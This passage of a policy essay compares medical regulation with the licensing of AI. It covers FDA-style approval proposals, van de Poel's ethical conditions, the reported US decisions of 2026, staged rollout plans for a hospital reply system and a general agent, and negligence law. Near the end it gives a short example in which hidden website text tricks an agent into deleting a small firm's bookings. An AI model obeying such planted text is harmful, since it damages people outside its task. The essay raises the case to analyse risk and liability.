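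Stricter rules would have delayed these products too. According to *New Proposed Treatments for Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, about 60 per cent of medical devices in the United States still reach the market through the 510(k) route, and only 10 per cent through full approval. Many of the 510(k) devices are minor changes to familiar products, so a long trial would cost a great deal and reveal little. This argument is weaker for permanent implants, because patients cannot simply stop using them.

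Heneghan and his colleagues want manufacturers to produce evidence of safety and effectiveness before full marketing approval, and they want a registry that follows every patient with an implant. Had DePuy first sold the ASR to 1,000 registered patients and waited five years, the difference between 109 revisions and 40 would have been plain, and about 92,000 people would not have received it. The same rule would have delayed the tougher plastic just as long, leaving some younger patients with a worse hip or in pain in the meantime. But the existing hips usually lasted at least ten years, so most patients would have lost little by waiting.

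## Applying the medical steps to AI: where the comparison holds, where it fails, and a worked example

Manufacturers could sell vaginal mesh and metal hip implants without first showing in patients that they worked, and most AI developers have the same freedom. Several researchers and public figures want to treat AI developers more like drug companies, which need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug.

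### Who wants to treat AI like a drug

A detailed proposal came from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts. It concerns foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. The institute, a British research body, judged these models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical device, and more novel. It wants a regulator to approve each model before sale, with the burden of proof on the developer, and to approve high-risk applications separately. Outside auditors would test the models. The regulator would need a budget like those in aviation or nuclear power. (Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has more than 1,000 staff.)

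In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which developers would release certain models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). He was thinking mainly of models, such as Claude Mythos, that could expose weaknesses in computer networks.

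Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, made the same comparison on a podcast that October. IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports him saying that a drug company has to spend about a billion dollars persuading the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. Hinton thinks AI is too valuable to science, medicine and education to stop, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), but he wants companies to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

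### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) starts from research ethics instead of drug licensing. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its effects. By this definition, Google's computerised glasses were experimental, unlike a bridge of a familiar design. He adapted the requirements of three research codes, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, into sixteen conditions.

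| Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor; be able and willing to change or stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; avoid becoming locked in to the technology; do not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for what |
| Respecting people's choices | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let those affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
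| Fairness | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible, or compensate for it |

Many of the conditions about harm address a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change while nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel's answer is to introduce the technology gradually and watch its effects.

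He requires only a reason to expect some social benefit, not that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate either well enough. This condition is nearly as easy to meet as the "some chance of benefit" in *Simms*, so the other conditions have to provide most of the protection.

The largest change from medicine is that a public body's approval replaces each person's consent. Van de Poel gives three reasons. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect. If everyone had to consent, one person could block something that would benefit millions. And the information people would need to give consent may not exist yet. But a majority could vote to put all the risk on a minority, so he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal, fair shares and compensation.

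Van de Poel does not say which bodies count as democratically legitimate. A parliament would, and presumably a regulator applying a published law would too. A company's board or a vote among its customers would not, because neither represents the people the product might hurt. He also says that his conditions are not a checklist and that strong moral reasons can override one of them. That is sensible, but someone other than the developer then has to judge whether the reasons are strong enough.

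### The case against approval before release

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, argues that excessive caution kills people. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for angina and high blood pressure. The article cites estimates that this and related delays cost thousands of lives a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug kills someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for one, so they have a reason to be too careful. Delaying a general-purpose model could do even more damage, because it would hold back medical diagnosis, drug discovery and computer security at the same time.

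The article's other objections concern how AI differs from drugs. A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas a model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. Researchers can test a drug for a specific use, but a general-purpose model has countless uses. Start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot afford the lawyers and delays that large companies can. In the United States, requiring a licence for a system that produces speech might violate the First Amendment.

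In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that AI is ready for an approval system, though they do not oppose one in principle. Drug approval works because a regulator can identify the molecule, knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can see that the company has done the tests. An AI regulator could not count on any of these. Companies also do less testing once they have approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they owed.

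The AI Now Institute, an American research group that favours stronger regulation, consulted experts on the FDA and on AI and concluded that drug-style review suits applications best, because a regulator can check whether a particular product is safe and effective at its task. Such review may be unworkable for base models, since nobody can list all their possible harms in advance. The group suggested that the way regulators handle risks to the whole financial system might be a better guide for these models. It said developers should at least document how they trained a model, so that others can evaluate the products built on it.

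### How good are these objections?

Delaying a useful product does harm, but this has to be weighed against the harm a review prevents by stopping dangerous products. Suppose a model would save 100 lives a month and a review takes three months, so 300 people die because of the delay. The review is still worthwhile if it has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster that would kill more than 30,000 people, or a 10 per cent chance of preventing one that would kill more than 3,000. This favours reviewing the most powerful systems and leaving most narrow tools alone.

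It is misleading to compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with a model's useful life of 10 to 15 months, because the longer period covers everything from the drug's discovery to its approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 per cent of a model's useful life, which is substantial but does not amount to a ban.

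A better objection is that a base model has no single use, and AI Now is right that a regulator cannot certify one as safe for everything. But a regulator can test a base model for particular dangers, such as the ability to break into computer networks, and leave medical or financial uses to a second review. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two approvals would work this way.

The institute accepts that approval could favour large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for small ones with few users. These would help most start-ups, but it would be a mistake to apply them to a small laboratory that publishes a dangerous model, because the danger depends on what the model can do rather than how many customers the laboratory has.

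Requiring approval can also lead companies to learn more about their products, a benefit its opponents tend to leave out. A report by the AI Now Institute (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies might likewise study their models more closely if they needed approval to sell them. AI Now would also make them show what good a product does, which Hassett's phrase "proven safe" does not cover.

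### How close the United States came to licensing in 2026

The White House chief of staff played down Hassett's plan, and on 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony, according to Görgen (2026) in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. Trump signed an order on 2 June. It told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers, according to Reddy in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order also provided for government access to models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

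The government nevertheless controlled two major releases that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

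Conner fairly calls the result a de facto licensing system, since officials could decide when a model came out and who could use it. But a drug company knows what evidence it needs for approval, while the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes FDA-style approval of AI, complained that developers had no clear public standard for what makes a model safe. An elected government made these decisions, so they have some claim to democratic legitimacy, but the public cannot check them against rules it has not seen. The order also deals mainly with hacking, not with harms such as bad medical advice.

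### Seven differences between medicine and AI

AI can harm people who never agreed to use it. AI Now distinguishes the organisations that buy a system from the people they use it on, who often have much less power. Some medical treatments also put other people at risk. Overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other patients, and the weakened virus in oral polio vaccine can spread to people who have not taken it. Public authorities have to weigh such risks, because a patient cannot consent on behalf of everyone else exposed. The medical comparison therefore still holds for these harms, but with public health as the model rather than the agreement between a doctor and a patient.

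Millions of people can start using an AI system in the same week. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and its maker takes four weeks to notice. The expected number of people harmed in that time is 0.4 for a new drug with 10,000 patients and 1,200 for an AI system with 30 million users. Having more users also makes rare harms easier to detect, but only if someone is recording them.

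Copies of an AI system also share their weaknesses, so a criminal who finds a way to manipulate one copy can use the same method on the others. In medicine, one patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient ill. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so a long run of harmless use reveals little about an attack that nobody has tried yet.

AI has no equivalent of a stable dose. A slightly higher dose of a drug usually has a slightly stronger effect, which gives doctors some warning, but giving an AI system a single new permission, such as access to a bank account, can create a new kind of harm.

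Developers change AI systems after release, whereas a drug company cannot quietly alter a molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning a model, or connecting it to other software, can change its risks. New surgical operations are a closer comparison than drugs, because surgeons also keep changing them, and under the IDEAL framework they record each change. A hospital using AI can go further than recording changes and insist on a fixed version, though users of a public system usually cannot.

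Whether AI is easier to withdraw than a drug depends on how the developer releases it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Even a system that the developer can still switch off may be hard to give up if the organisation using it has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

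Finally, most people who use AI do not have a fatal illness. Jonathan Simms's prognosis left him with very little to lose, which was a large part of the case for giving him pentosan. Someone who asks an AI system to book a holiday has a great deal to lose and not much to gain. Most users are therefore more like healthy volunteers, for whom committees accept only small risks. Even Resnik's proposed limit for volunteers, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, would allow 300,000 serious injuries among 30 million users. Some people do have a desperate need, such as a patient whose disease no doctor can identify. That need justifies giving them access, much as patients get untested drugs through expanded access, but it does not justify releasing the system to everyone.

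The case for releasing an AI system quickly is weaker than the case for trying an untested treatment, mainly because the system has many users and there is no fatal illness to treat. The medical steps are still useful, but a developer needs much stronger evidence than a doctor with one dying patient.

### Two deployments, step by step

Suppose patients at home send a hospital 50 messages a night, which a nurse now answers in the morning. The hospital wants an AI system to answer immediately, without staff reading the replies. The main danger is a reply that reassures someone who needs urgent care. Assume that nurses send a dangerous reply to one message in 1,000.

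A company wants to release a general-purpose agent that can read websites, send messages, make payments and run programs. Each user gives it about ten tasks a week. Serious harm here means an injury, a loss of more than £10,000 or a break-in to someone else's computer system. The company will tolerate one lesser mistake, such as deleting the wrong file, in every 10,000 tasks.

The table gives each a cautious plan. The fourth column uses the rule of three.

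| Stage | Size | Supervision | Harm rate still possible if reviewers find none | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 300 replies | A nurse approves each reply before the patient sees it | 1 in 100 | 2 dangerous drafts |
| Hospital 2 | 1,000 replies | A nurse reads each reply within 15 minutes of sending | 1 in 333 | 4 dangerous replies, or 1 serious injury |
| Hospital 3 | 10,000 messages, half answered by AI at random | A nurse reads the AI's replies in the morning | 1 in 1,667 | 8 more seriously harmed patients in the AI group than in the other |
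| Hospital 4 | About 18,000 replies a year | Staff read a tenth, and all those to patients who then need emergency care | 1 in 600 from a year's random sample | 4 dangerous replies per 1,000 sampled |
| Agent 1 | 1,000 users, 10,000 tasks | The user approves every action | 1 in 3,333 | 1 serious harm, or 4 lesser mistakes |
| Agent 2 | 10,000 users, 100,000 tasks | The agent cannot pay or contact strangers | 1 in 33,333 | 1 serious harm, or 18 lesser mistakes |
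| Agent 3 | 300,000 users, 3 million tasks | Full permissions, with a spending limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 serious harm, or 335 lesser mistakes |
| Agent 4 | 30 million users, 300 million tasks a week | Automatic monitoring only | Not known before release | 1 break-in, or more than 300 other serious harms in a week |

The thresholds allow for some bad luck. If the hospital's AI is as good as a nurse, it has a 4 per cent chance of failing stage 1 by producing two dangerous drafts. If it is ten times worse, the chance is 80 per cent. At stage 2, the chance of failing is 2 per cent for a system as good as a nurse and 73 per cent for one that is five times worse. Passing does not prove that a system is safe. One that sends three dangerous replies in 1,000 would pass stage 2, although its true rate of dangerous replies could be as high as 1 in 130.

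Stage 3 needs a comparison because waiting until morning is also dangerous. Suppose ten patients in each group would come to serious harm if the AI made no difference. Chance alone would then produce a gap of eight at the end about 5 per cent of the time. A rule that stopped the trial after a single injury could end a service that was saving more people than it hurt.

The agent's first three stages involve far more cases than the hospital's, yet they provide less reassurance. After 3 million harmless tasks, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in a million, which would mean 300 cases a week after full release. To lower that limit to one case a week, the company would have to observe 900 million harmless tasks, or three weeks of full public use. The company therefore cannot get this evidence before full release unless it expands much more slowly.

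| Step | Hospital replies | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expert support | Passes if clinicians outside the project support the plan | Cannot be assessed, because experts have no agreed standard |
| Classification and review | Passes with an ethics committee's approval | Fails, because no independent body has to review it |
| Justifying the uncertainty | Passes, because experts could disagree about whether a quick AI reply is better than waiting | Cannot be assessed as a whole, only use by use |
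| Consent | Passes if patients know that nobody will read the reply and can choose a nurse | Passes for users, fails for everyone else |
| Small first exposure | Passes | Passes for ordinary mistakes; cannot be assessed for deliberate attacks |
| Gradual expansion | Passes if stage 3 goes well | Fails at stage 4, when the number of users rises a hundredfold |
| Monitoring | Passes if an outside group sees the results | Fails for strangers, who may not know which system harmed them |
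| Stopping | Passes while nurses can take over again | Passes on the company's servers, fails if it publishes the weights |

The hospital would fail the second step if it began with replies that no one had checked. The scheme that Allen and colleagues propose requires people to check the outputs of any tool whose use is innovative or experimental. The hospital could remove the checks only after stage 3, once someone outside the team had agreed that the risk was low enough for standard use. Stage 3 also counts as research because it uses random allocation, so the hospital needs an ethics committee's approval before starting it.

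The hospital should also ask for consent during the day, when patients sign up for messaging, because a frightened patient at two in the morning would find it hard to study a notice about error rates. It should exclude young children at first and keep a nurse available at night for at least the first year. If the supplier updates the model, the hospital should go back to stage 1, which takes only six nights.

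The company could avoid some of the agent's failures by asking an outside body to review the release, keeping the weights private, setting up a public address for complaints, and tripling its users at each stage instead of multiplying them by a hundred. It would still lack the consent of strangers, which only approval by a legitimate public body could replace.

### What a court could make of them

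A patient injured by one of the hospital's replies could cite *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) as a precedent. A hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital liable for the misleading information. A hospital would be unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that software gave the answer.

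If the hospital had completed all the stages, it would have a good defence of its decision to use the AI, because independent clinicians supported the plan and someone had weighed the risks. If it had skipped them, a court could apply the Bolitho qualification and find no logical reason for omitting such easy precautions. The hospital could also lose on consent, as the surgeon did in Mr Mills's case, if it had not told the patient that nobody would read the message. The patient would still have to prove causation. She would probably succeed if the reply had persuaded her not to call an ambulance, but not if she would have waited until morning anyway.

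A stranger harmed by the agent would find it harder to sue. Suppose hidden text on a website tricks the agent into deleting a small firm's bookings. The firm's owner never accepted the developer's terms, so they do not bind her. But English negligence law seldom compensates a stranger for purely financial loss. Even if she could claim for that loss, she would have to show that more careful testing would have prevented this attack. The developer's records from the earlier stages could help her if they showed that the developer had seen similar mistakes and carried on.

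Some steps in the table cannot be assessed because evidence is missing. In a negligence claim, that gap counts against the injured person, who has to prove the case. Under the approval system Hinton wants, it would count against the developer, who could not release the agent without that evidence.
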